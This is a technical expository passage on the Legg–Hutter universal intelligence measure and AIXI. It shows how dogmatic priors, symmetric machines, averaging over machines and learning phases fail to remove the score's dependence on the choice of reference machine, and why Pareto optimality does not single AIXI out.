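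The environment conveys the goal through rewards that signal how well the agent is doing, because explaining a goal in words would limit the measure to agents that understand language. The "wide range" is the set of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People are expected to do the same in IQ tests: when asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. Each environment $\mu$ therefore gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, as in AIXI's prior, so that on average agents that expect simple explanations to hold score higher.

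Legg and Hutter use another example to distinguish intelligence from success. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player says "yes", without knowing that the questioner will shoot whoever says it in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the action most likely to succeed given what the agent could know. Their weighting is meant to do this, since a game with the shooting rule should take a longer program than one without it, and so get less weight. Whether it does take a longer program depends on the machine used to measure program length.

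Legg and Hutter rejected geometric discounting because any fixed horizon is too short for some task, and because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". Instead, they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They kept the reference machine as a parameter and relied on the invariance theorem to make the choice of machine harmless, writing that the theorem's constant would be small for reasonable machines.

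*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. However, weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of environments, so every prior favours some environments over almost all the rest.

### The score is a value in the mixture

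Leike and Hutter use a discounted version of the score and the wider class of environments that AIXI's prior covers. They also write the universal mixture $\xi$ as a subscript, since they compare several:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi,$$

where each $V$ is a value at the start, before any history. The second equality holds because a value is an expectation. The mixture gives every history the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual environments give it, so the expected reward in the mixture is the weighted average of the expected rewards.

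The three two-lever environments from earlier show how the score works. On the first machine, $\nu_1$ has a 1-bit program and the other two have 2-bit programs. On a second machine, $\nu_3$ has the 1-bit program. The discount factor is 0.99. The learner in the table pulls the left lever first and keeps pulling it if that gives a reward. Otherwise, it pulls the right lever until that gives no reward, then goes back to the left lever permanently.

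| Policy | Value in $\nu_1$ | Value in $\nu_2$ | Value in $\nu_3$ | Score, weights ½, ¼, ¼ | Score, weights ¼, ¼, ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Always right | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| Learner | 0.498 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.747 | 0.870 |

Moving one bit from one program to another reverses the order of the two fixed policies. The learner scores higher than both on either machine. It is optimal for the first set of weights, and on the second it falls only 0.002 short of the best possible score, 0.872. When it guesses wrong, it loses a pull or two before it uses the evidence to correct itself. None of these environments contains a trap, whereas the proofs that follow depend on traps.

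AIXI maximizes value in $\xi$, so by definition it has the highest possible $\Upsilon_\xi$ score. Its top score is therefore no evidence that it is intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the score grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to mirror AIXI's equations. The top score also belongs only to the AIXI built on the same $\xi$ as the score.

An older optimality result turns out to be the same statement. Hutter called a policy $\pi$ balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy $\tilde\pi$,

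$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V^\pi_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big) \geq 0.$$

A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, against every rival $\tilde\pi$, its gains in some environments make up for its losses in others when weighted by the prior. The weighted sum of these gains and losses equals $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) - \Upsilon_\xi(\tilde\pi)$, so the condition means that no policy has a higher score than $\pi$. Any dependence of the score on the prior therefore carries over to Hutter's theorem that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal. Plain Pareto optimality is a different property, which doesn't use weights.

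### Which scores are possible

No policy scores 0 or 1, because every universal prior gives some weight to heaven and hell, two computable environments that pay reward 1 and reward 0 forever whatever the agent does. Heaven's weight keeps every score above 0, and hell's keeps every score below 1. AIXI attains the highest possible score, and the lowest belongs to what Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, an agent that minimizes expected reward in $\xi$. They note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward $r$ by $1 - r$ turns a minimizer into a maximizer. An agent that scores near the minimum is therefore very capable but pursues the wrong goal, while an incompetent agent will usually score somewhere in between.

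AIXI is not computable, so no program attains the highest or lowest possible score exactly. But computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. The proof uses a program that stores the policy's early moves in a lookup table and does anything afterwards, since discounting makes the later steps count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table of AIXI's first 459 moves gives a score within 0.01 of the maximum.

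A table is a computable policy, so the theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on what anyone could build. With only two possible percepts per step, a table for 459 moves needs about $10^{138}$ entries. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no method for filling it in. A high score also does not imply that the agent learns or plans in any ordinary sense, since someone with unlimited storage could write down all the right reactions in advance.

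Some scores between the lowest and the highest may be unattainable. Suppose a prior gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment that sends the agent to heaven if its first action is $\alpha$ and to hell if it is $\beta$. A policy that starts with $\alpha$ then scores above 0.999 and one that starts with $\beta$ scores below 0.001, so no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

That gap exists only for deterministic policies, the only kind the 2015 paper considers. In the thesis, Leike also allows policies that randomize, which makes every score between the lowest and the highest attainable. An agent can get any of these scores by choosing at random, once at the start, whether to follow AIXI or the corresponding reward-minimizing policy. The probability of each choice determines the score, and equal probabilities give the midpoint. Computable randomized policies can also come arbitrarily close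 to every score in the range, using a similar table that stores approximate probabilities for each action. The score still depends just as much on the prior, which determines the lowest and highest scores and which policies come near them.

### AIXI near the bottom and "do nothing" near the top

Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one universal mixture can score almost as badly as possible on an intelligence measure built from another. For a measure $\Upsilon_\xi$, a table of the reward-minimizing agent's first 459 moves defines a computable policy. A second AIXI with a strong enough dogmatic prior for this policy makes the same 459 moves, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its $\Upsilon_\xi$ score is within 0.01 of the minimum. This agent still maximizes expected reward under its own prior, so it has the top score on the measure built from that prior.

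One can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure. This needs no dogmatic prior and only one fact about the agent, its first action. Call that action $a$. Let $\nu$ be the environment in which opening with $a$ leads to hell and any other opening leads to heaven. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, set

$$\xi' = 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi.$$

This is a universal mixture by the lemma on mixing mixtures. AIXI opens with $a$ and earns nothing in $\nu$, so its score is at most $0.99 \cdot 0 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.01$. A policy that opens with any other action scores at least $0.99 \cdot 1 = 0.99$, even if it acts at random afterwards. AIXI scores low because of its first action, which it chose before it had any data, and later learning cannot make up for it. This is the hidden gunman construction, moved to the first round and given almost all the weight.

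The thesis requires AIXI to choose its action deterministically, a condition the 2015 statement leaves implicit. If two first actions were tied and the agent chose between them at random, it would fall into the trap only some of the time.

A similar result holds, though with different numbers, for Legg and Hutter's original weights, which have the exact form $2^{-K}$ and so allow no single index in the list of environments a weight of 0.99. On a machine where the one-bit program 0 stands for the trap environment and every program of the old machine still runs after a prefix of seven 1s, the trap has a weight of one half and everything else together weighs at most 1/128. AIXI then scores below 0.01 and its rivals at least 0.5. Legg and Hutter's version also does not use discounting, but the trap environment can give its whole reward of 1 in a single step.

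For any computable policy, there is also a universal mixture on which the policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. One such mixture is the dogmatic mixture for that policy. The AIXI agent defined by this mixture has nearly the same value as the policy in every environment, so the two have nearly the same score on any measure. AIXI has the highest score on the measure defined by its own mixture, so the policy's score on that measure is close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

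The highest score on such a measure can be low. If doing nothing has value 0.2 in $\xi$, it scores about 0.1 on the dogmatic measure, because the weights in that mixture add up to only about one half. No other policy scores noticeably more, so the ranking fails. With a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives every policy the same score, so all policies tie for most intelligent.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their theorems concern the choice of universal Turing machine, and the definition of a universal prior does not constrain that choice enough to determine which agents score highest. Once the machine is fixed, every policy has a definite score.

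### Hibbard's warning and the problem of having no bias

Bill Hibbard had found part of this earlier. In a December 2008 draft and then in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a December 2009 journal article, he showed that the Legg–Hutter measure can be unbiased only if one restricts which universal machines may define it. He also adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states instead of unlimited memory, and proved a "no free lunch" result for that version.

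No-free-lunch theorems originated in work on search and learning algorithms. They usually show that if all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average, because each problem that suits a method is offset by another that defeats it. The indifference prior produces the same effect in Leike and Hutter's setting by averaging over every way of relabelling the agent's actions. Treating all environments alike therefore cannot make a measure fair, because the measure would then fail to distinguish between agents. In a 2008 draft, Hibbard took his own no-free-lunch result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

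### A test that runs on a computer

Legg himself had to choose a reference machine when he and Veness turned the score into a test for real agents, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the test samples programs instead. It draws random bits until they form a complete program for the reference machine, runs the agent in the environment that program describes, records the total reward, and averages over many programs. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight.

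The test uses BF as its reference machine, a programming language with eight symbols in which every string of symbols is a valid program. It places the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape and reads a reward between −100 and 100, then an observation, from the output tape. An added instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments need not be deterministic. The test discards programs that exceed 1,000 steps of computation in any cycle, since no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Episodes have a fixed length, and the test does not discount rewards, because discounting would give the least weight to the later cycles, where an agent has learned most.

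Legg and Veness say that there is no canonical universal machine and that the choice can significantly affect the results. On a machine resembling the language Lisp, environments with short descriptions in terms of lists would dominate, and a developer could raise an agent's score fastest by teaching it about lists. A machine like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Very simple machines favour small abstract puzzles, much like those in IQ tests. A complex machine could contain bizarre structures, so a sensible one would resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Legg and Veness preferred a simple machine for a first version because realistic ones are much harder to develop.

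They cited Hibbard for the worst case but expected the effect to be much milder for ordinary learning algorithms on a fairly natural reference machine. They thought the choice of machine would matter, but perhaps not enough to prevent a useful test. They were more confident about AIXI, saying it would score highly on any reference machine if agents could first train on samples from the test.

The 2015 results show that such training does not guarantee AIXI a high score if the agent produces its own training data. On the measure rigged against AIXI's first move, practice could reveal that this move earns no reward and lead the agent to change it. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would stick to its policy during practice as long as the policy kept earning reward, and would finish training just as convinced that the policy was right.

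### Symmetric machines

Legg and Veness also used the first bit of every program to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. Each environment then has an equally likely counterpart with opposite rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, developed this idea into a condition on universal machines and offered it as a partial answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what properties a good machine should have.

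They let rewards range from −1 to 1. The dual of an environment reverses every reward, and the dual of an agent behaves as the agent would if it took rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. An agent's total reward in an environment is then the exact negative of its dual's total in the dual environment. If every environment is as complex as its dual, the two sets of weights match and

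$$\Upsilon(\overline{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

for every agent $\pi$ with dual $\overline{\pi}$. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0.

They also give an informal reason to want this symmetry. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start and acts as $\pi$ on heads and as its dual on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but seems to make no real difference to its intelligence. If an agent and its dual should have the same score only when that score is zero, the coin-tossing agent must score zero, so the scores of $\pi$ and its dual must sum to zero.

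Symmetric machines are easy to construct. Alexander and Hutter take any universal machine and require each program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. POS runs the program as before and NEG runs it with the rewards reversed, so an environment and its dual always have programs of the same length (given a suitable encoding of histories).

This changes one of the 2015 examples. On a symmetric measure "do nothing" always scores 0, so it can come near the top only if no agent scores far above 0. But a symmetric measure can still be rigged against agents that respond to reward. Suppose an environment first gives a reward of 0.1, then −0.9 if the agent goes left and 0.9 if it goes right. Its dual first gives −0.1, then 0.9 for left and −0.9 for right. An agent that goes left after a positive first reward and right after a negative one totals −0.8 in the first environment and −1 in the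 dual. An agent that does the opposite totals 1 and 0.8. If the two environments share 99% of the weight equally, the agents score about −0.9 and 0.9. The measure is symmetric, yet putting that weight on a different environment and its dual could reverse the ranking.

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", since there may be many kinds of intelligence and each could have its own machine. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one would pick a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs.

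*Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue plays chess and fails at nearly everything else. A different prior can reverse this ranking. Suppose Deep Blue earns 1 in chess and 0 elsewhere, while the simple program earns 0.1 in chess and, generously, 1 everywhere else. Deep Blue then scores higher if chess has more than about 53% of the total weight. Scoring relative to a chosen prior is reasonable for someone who has decided what to test for, but it no longer serves the original score's purpose of determining which program is more intelligent in general.

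### The score in 2026

The measure is still used, though mostly to frame questions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to describe a continuum of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose writers include Legg and Hutter. The continuum includes AGI, a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, then superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, and AIXI at the far end. They say that their use of the score "is not literal". They rely on it for the ideas that intelligence comes in degrees and that there is a meaningful gap between human-level systems and much stronger ones.

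In explaining AIXI, they say that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. They limit their claim about AIXI's performance to this prior, under which no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI. Later, in discussing the theory's shortcomings, they note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice.

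The claim is right about the form of the prior. If the agent should be able to learn any computable environment, every such environment needs a positive weight. If description length in bits is the natural measure of simplicity, halving the weight for each additional bit is the natural rule. The resulting mixture also has the prediction guarantees described earlier. But the mixture rigged against AIXI's first move and the dogmatic mixtures have all these properties too. So first principles only narrow the choice to a family of priors, and the theorems compare priors within that family.

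Genewein and colleagues recall the usual reply to concerns about the choice of machine, that one machine can simulate another with a fixed number of extra bits of program length. This gives only a weak guarantee for intelligence scores. Suppose machine $U$ needs $c$ extra bits to run programs written for $U'$. Each environment then keeps at least a fraction $2^{-c}$ of its weight when moving from $U'$ to $U$, so a policy that scores $s$ on $U'$ scores at least $2^{-c}s$ on $U$. For $c = 1$, a score of 0.99 on $U'$ guarantees 0.495 on $U$. For $c = 10$, the guarantee falls below 0.001, and an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another takes far more than ten bits. In prediction, the same ten bits allow at most ten additional errors, however long the sequence. An intelligence score, by contrast, is an average taken from the start of the agent's life, and later evidence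 doesn't change its weights.

A better defence is that these results are worst cases. Leike and Hutter construct their machines to make a particular agent score badly, and their theorems do not show how much scores differ between two machines chosen for other reasons. In the lever example above, which has no traps, changing the machine lowered the learner's score by 0.002. It seems plausible that a broadly capable learner would beat a narrow one on most machines that give little weight to tailor-made traps, though nobody has proved this. That may be enough for the loose way Genewein and colleagues use the score. Any other way of comparing general systems also requires choosing which tasks count and by how much, and using a set of benchmarks makes that choice without stating the weights.

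As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. They would also compare a trained model only with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. This helps when the data are relevant to the question in dispute. A dogmatic prior survives any number of observations made while the agent follows the prior's policy, but a record of what happened when the agent itself did something else would refute it at once. Genewein and colleagues make a related point in passing, that watching others act may not be enough to learn to make decisions.

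The continuum of intelligence has a definite end only after someone has chosen a universal machine, so AIXI is hard to defend as its single endpoint. Each machine ranks agents in its own way and has its own AIXI at the top, and the AIXI for one machine can score within 0.01 of the minimum under another.

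## Can the bad priors be ruled out?

The obvious objection to the 2015 theorems, that their machines are contrived and any sensible choice avoids them, works only with a general rule that separates good machines from bad ones. A list of forbidden machines would not help, since anyone can build another with the same fault. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they offer them as a guide in the search for natural ones. Nobody would choose to build AIXI on a machine whose shortest programs threaten the agent with hell, for example.

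### Short compilers in both directions

Hutter's 2005 book suggested choosing a simple reference machine $U$ and accepting another machine $U'$ only if $U$ can run its programs with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse demand, that $U'$ should also run $U$'s programs with few extra bits. Both demands limit compiler size, the number of bits one universal machine needs in front of every program written for another. The aim is to exclude machines that give very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

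Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on these compiler sizes for their own bad machines:

| Bad machine $U'$ | Extra bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy, the threshold or the lifetime.

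Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 4 extra bits of program for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For example, suppose the dogmatic machine reads four bits and then runs $U$ on the rest of its input. If the four bits are all zero, it changes nothing. For the other fifteen combinations, it sends the agent to hell at the first departure from $\pi$. The ordinary mixture then has weight 1/16, so the value of departing is at most 0.0625, which is below 0.1. In the bandit where arm A gives a reward of 0.3 and arm B gives 0.9, two bits are enough to keep AIXI on arm A, because the ordinary mixture then has weight 1/4 and the value of choosing B is at most 0.25.

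Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes a program about as long as the description of $\pi$, plus a fixed overhead. A limit on the length of this program excludes machines that are dogmatic about an elaborate policy, such as one particular losing style of chess. But many of the worst policies, such as "stand still forever" and "always pull arm A", take only a few bits to describe in any ordinary language, so a limit loose enough to admit a variety of machines would also admit machines that are dogmatic about these policies.

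The rule works better against the indifference prior. For a lifetime of 459 steps, $U$ can run the bad machine with a short program, since the number 459 takes only nine binary digits to write. Running $U$ on the bad machine takes 459 bits, because a program for $U$ must come after a key of 459 zeros. A limit of 10 bits in that direction would therefore exclude this construction for every lifetime longer than 10 steps.

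Limits in both directions also give a weak guarantee. Suppose $U'$ needs $c$ extra bits to run $U$'s programs and $U$ needs $d$ extra bits to run those of $U'$. AIXI built on $U'$ then earns at least $2^{-(c+d)}$ of the best possible score on the measure that $U$ defines. This follows from applying the earlier bound on score changes once in each direction, since AIXI built on $U'$ has the top score on the measure that $U'$ defines. The guarantee is a quarter of the best score with one bit each way, and about one part in 17 million with 4 bits one way and 20 the other.

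Even a strict limit only requires a machine to be close to the reference machine. As Leike and Hutter concede, this moves the problem to the choice of reference. If the limits are the same in both directions, a test that rejects the dogmatic machine with the ordinary one as reference would also reject the ordinary machine with the dogmatic one as reference.

A symmetric machine can still be dogmatic, so Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition does not fill this gap. Suppose an environment copies a symmetric mixture on the first step and continues to do so for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, the environment gives −1 forever if the first reward was positive, 1 forever if it was negative, and 0 forever if it was 0. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric machine can give it any weight below 1. An agent whose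 first reward is positive then faces a dogmatic threat.

### Müller's random walk

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He starts with a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, prints $s$ on random input with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input is 0, and if its input begins with 1 it runs $U_{\text{nice}}$ on the rest. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal, yet it prints $s$ with a probability of more than one half. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to simulate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to simulate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because its input must include $s$. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general.

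Müller turned this into a random walk over machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads one random bit. The machine then treats the rest of its input as some other machine would from the start, so the walk moves to that other machine. At least one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, and if only one does, the walk takes it. Over many steps, the walk should often visit machines that are easy to simulate and rarely visit the others. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed number, and these shares added up to 1, they would form a stationary distribution. He could then average the machines' predictions with these shares as weights, and the result would not depend on where the walk began.

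Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. He constructed an infinite sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zero, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on, and otherwise it behaves like $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the sequence is universal, because a run of zeros always leads to the ordinary machine. But that run has a probability of only $2^{-i}$, so the walk stays in the sequence forever with probability

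$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdot \tfrac{15}{16} \cdots \approx 0.289.$$

The walk therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning to $M_1$. Because every universal machine can simulate every other, the walk eventually leaves each one for good, and the long-run share of time it spends at any machine is zero. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the sequence mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

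One might leave such machines out, and Müller describes restricted sets that do have a stationary distribution. In one of them, any machine starts to behave like one chosen machine whenever a fixed string $u$ appears in its input. The chosen machine then has a stationary probability of at least $2^{-|u|}$, or 1/1024 for a 10-bit string. But the distribution depends on the choice of $u$ and of that machine, so the method again relies on a reference machine.

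Even with a stationary distribution, dogmatic machines might not have been rare. Müller's bounds on the shares depend on compiler sizes. With the sizes from the 2015 table and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they would allow the dogmatic machine to have anything from a small fraction of the ordinary machine's share to 16 times as much. (Müller's machines print strings and take no actions, so the bounds would first have to be extended to environments.)

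Müller also gives a more general argument against finding a natural choice. If a set of machines has a stationary distribution, it still has one after all the strings the machines print are renamed by some computable rule, and nothing in the theory favours the old names. He concludes that this ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine, including attempts that use no random walk. He does not prove this, but it is hard to see how a purely mathematical criterion could prefer one set of names. For agents, rewards have a fixed meaning, so a renaming that swaps reward 0 and reward 1 makes a difference. Observations have no fixed meaning, so they can still be renamed.

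### Averaging over all machines

If no universal machine deserves preference, one could give each a weight and average their priors. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies this mixture as an idealized model of how a system like a language model learns from a collection of separate documents. The weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. Each new document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability the machine assigned to it, so machines that fit the data better gain weight relative to the others.

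Young proves that averaging leaves the class of possible priors exactly as it was. Every average over all universal machines is a universal mixture, because one can multiply out the weights. The converse also holds, and its proof is short. Let $\xi$ be any universal mixture and let $c$ be any average that gives every universal machine a positive weight. Since $c$ belongs to the class that $\xi$ covers, $\xi$ gives it some weight. Choose a positive $\delta$ smaller than that weight, subtract it, and rescale what remains. The result is another universal mixture $\xi'$, and

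$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\, c.$$

The right-hand side is an average over all universal machines in which one machine has nearly all the weight and the others share the rest. Young's theorem concerns the prediction of sequences, but the same algebra applies to mixtures of environments. A dogmatic prior is therefore also an average over all machines, with a lopsided hyperprior. As Young notes, the method depends on the choice of hyperprior just as Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of machine. Equal weights cannot serve as a neutral choice, since there are infinitely many machines.

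Young presents the theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's question of how to identify natural machines. A notion of naturalness that is useful for induction has to forbid some universal machines or some weightings, since allowing arbitrary weights on all of them would bring back every prior. The theorem leaves this possible, because it covers only averages that include every universal mixture, but it does not show which machines to forbid.

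A stricter definition of "universal" would not exclude the dogmatic machines either. Young compares three definitions. The loosest requires only that a machine can print every string. A stricter one requires it to give every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other machine gives it. The strictest requires it to run every other machine's programs after a suitable prefix. The four-bit dogmatic machine described above meets the strictest definition, because it can run any program for $U$ after a prefix of four zeros.

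For prediction, enough data makes up for a poor hyperprior. Young shows that the total excess loss over a whole set of documents, measured in bits, is less than $-\log_2$ of the weight on the machine that generated them. If that weight is one in a million, the total stays below about 20 bits, so over a thousand documents the excess loss averages less than about 0.02 bits per document.

### Is the Solomonoff prior objective?

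Defenders of Solomonoff's method often rely on such guarantees when they call its prior objective. Neth disputes this claim in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a prior based on Python should favour another zero. On some other machine, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter, and the preference is reversed. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle about the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the green emeralds found so far are also grue, and whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which words a language treats as basic.

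The usual answer to this objection is that, with probability 1, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Another common objection is that no program can compute the prior, and the usual answer is to use a computable approximation. Neth argues that one cannot give both answers.

His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step the bit to which the distribution gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the distribution never gives its next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior therefore excludes some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones.

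The theorem that guarantees convergence does not apply when one distribution gives positive probability to something that another excludes. Neth illustrates this with two distributions, one that treats every bit as a fair coin toss and one that gives probability 1 to an endless run of zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the endless run probability zero and the second still gives it probability 1, and more zeros will not bring them any closer. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved more generally that if one distribution gives positive probability to something that another excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement on the same evidence. Neth applies this result to the approximations.

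Neth considers whether someone could adopt the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to report what it implies. He doubts it, because it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. If he is right, one must either give up guaranteed convergence, which leaves the choice of machine unexplained, or accept a prior that no one can use. He adds that this is a problem for anyone who wants a universal prior that assumes nothing about the world beyond computability, but not for Bayesians who regard a prior as a personal assumption.

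The convergence argument fails for agents even with unlimited computation, because two AIXIs with different priors may act differently and so never see the same data. Convergence can at most support the claim that the prior is objective for prediction.

### A forced learning phase or a better prior

If the agents' beliefs stay different because they see different data, a designer could give both the same data. During a learning phase, an operator would override the agent's choices and make it try many actions, and the agent would update on the results. This would work against the original dogmatic prior, which a single forced pull of arm B refutes. No one would have to find the one correct prior, since enough varied experience should bring agents with different universal priors to similar beliefs. A very unreasonable prior would need a very long learning phase, so the designer would still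 have to start from a reasonable one, but this is a much looser requirement than finding the correct one.

However, no phase of fixed length works for every universal prior. If the phase lasts $T$ steps, the dogmatic environment can be modified to copy $\xi$ up to step $T$ whatever the agent does, and to lead to hell only if the agent departs from $\pi$ after that. This environment predicts the result of every forced action exactly as $\xi$ does, so its share of the weight does not change during the phase. An agent with this prior could receive a reward of 0.9 from arm B a thousand times and still return to arm A as soon as the operator stopped controlling it. The modification adds little to the program's length, because the program only has to specify $T$ as well.

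These delayed threats are as contrived as the original one, and a designer could hope to avoid them by choosing an ordinary programming language. But some hypotheses cannot be tested safely. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to a world like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No responsible operator would ever test this, so the agent would leave the learning phase still believing it. Or suppose an experiment could decide between two theories of physics but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is given everything already known, and so partly on the prior.

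This second case is also a reason not to fix a minimum rate of exploration for all agents, because the right amount depends on what the untried actions might do. An agent with a good prior would not need such a rule, and an agent with a bad prior would still have its errors about untestable matters after the learning phase. By this argument, a universal prior is not enough, and the designer needs a better one.

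Relying on a better prior alone has two difficulties. First, a correct prior might not determine how a real agent behaves early on, because the agent needs time to work out what its prior implies. Its early decisions would rest on unfinished calculations, so it would still benefit from a period in which its mistakes did little harm. Second, the agent's choices depend only on the product of a world's probability and the value the agent places on outcomes there. Doubling a world's probability therefore changes those choices in the same way as doubling the importance of everything that happens in it. So even a complete record of how someone would choose does not determine a unique prior, which makes it harder to say which prior is correct.

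A learning phase can correct errors that a safe test would reveal, provided the prior does not favour delayed threats. It cannot show how dangerous the untested actions are, so the agent's estimate of that danger still depends on the prior, and therefore on the choice of machine.

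## Criteria of optimality that do not use a prior

A designer who cannot settle on a prior might judge agents by a criterion that gives environments no weights. No policy can meet the most demanding criteria of this kind. A policy cannot get a reward of 1 at every step in an environment where no action gives 1. It also cannot be sure to act optimally from the first step without knowing which environment is the true one. If action $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ to hell in one environment, and the reverse holds in another, any first move is wrong in one of them. Weaker criteria compare policies in each environment separately, without averaging, or consider only an agent's long-run behaviour.

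### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy has at least the same starting value in every environment and a higher one in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property for any universal prior. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible weighted average of these values. Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, which is impossible.

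Leike and Hutter showed that Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Take the earlier bandit, with 0.3 for arm A and 0.9 for arm B, and a discount factor of 0.99. Let $\pi$ always pull A, and let $\tilde\pi$ pull B at step 3 and A at every other step. In this bandit $\tilde\pi$ has a value of about 0.306, compared with 0.3 for $\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ looks better.

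A single environment in which $\pi$ does better is enough to show that $\tilde\pi$ is not better in every environment. Both policies begin with two pulls of A and two rewards of 0.3. Leike and Hutter's construction gives those two rewards whatever the agent does, and then depends only on the action at step 3. If the agent pulls A, it gets reward 1 forever, and otherwise 0 forever. In this environment, $\pi$ has a value of 0.986 and $\tilde\pi$ has a value of 0.006.

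The same construction works for any pair of policies. If $\tilde\pi$ beats $\pi$ in some environment, there must be a history that both can reach and after which they act differently, at some step $k$. In an environment that replays this history and then rewards $\pi$'s choice, the value of $\pi$ is higher by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$. Leike and Hutter call such environments the "buddy environments" of $\pi$. Each is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since a program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Any policy that does better than $\pi$ in one environment therefore does worse in another. Every policy is thus Pareto optimal, so this criterion does not distinguish AIXI from a policy that does nothing. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies.

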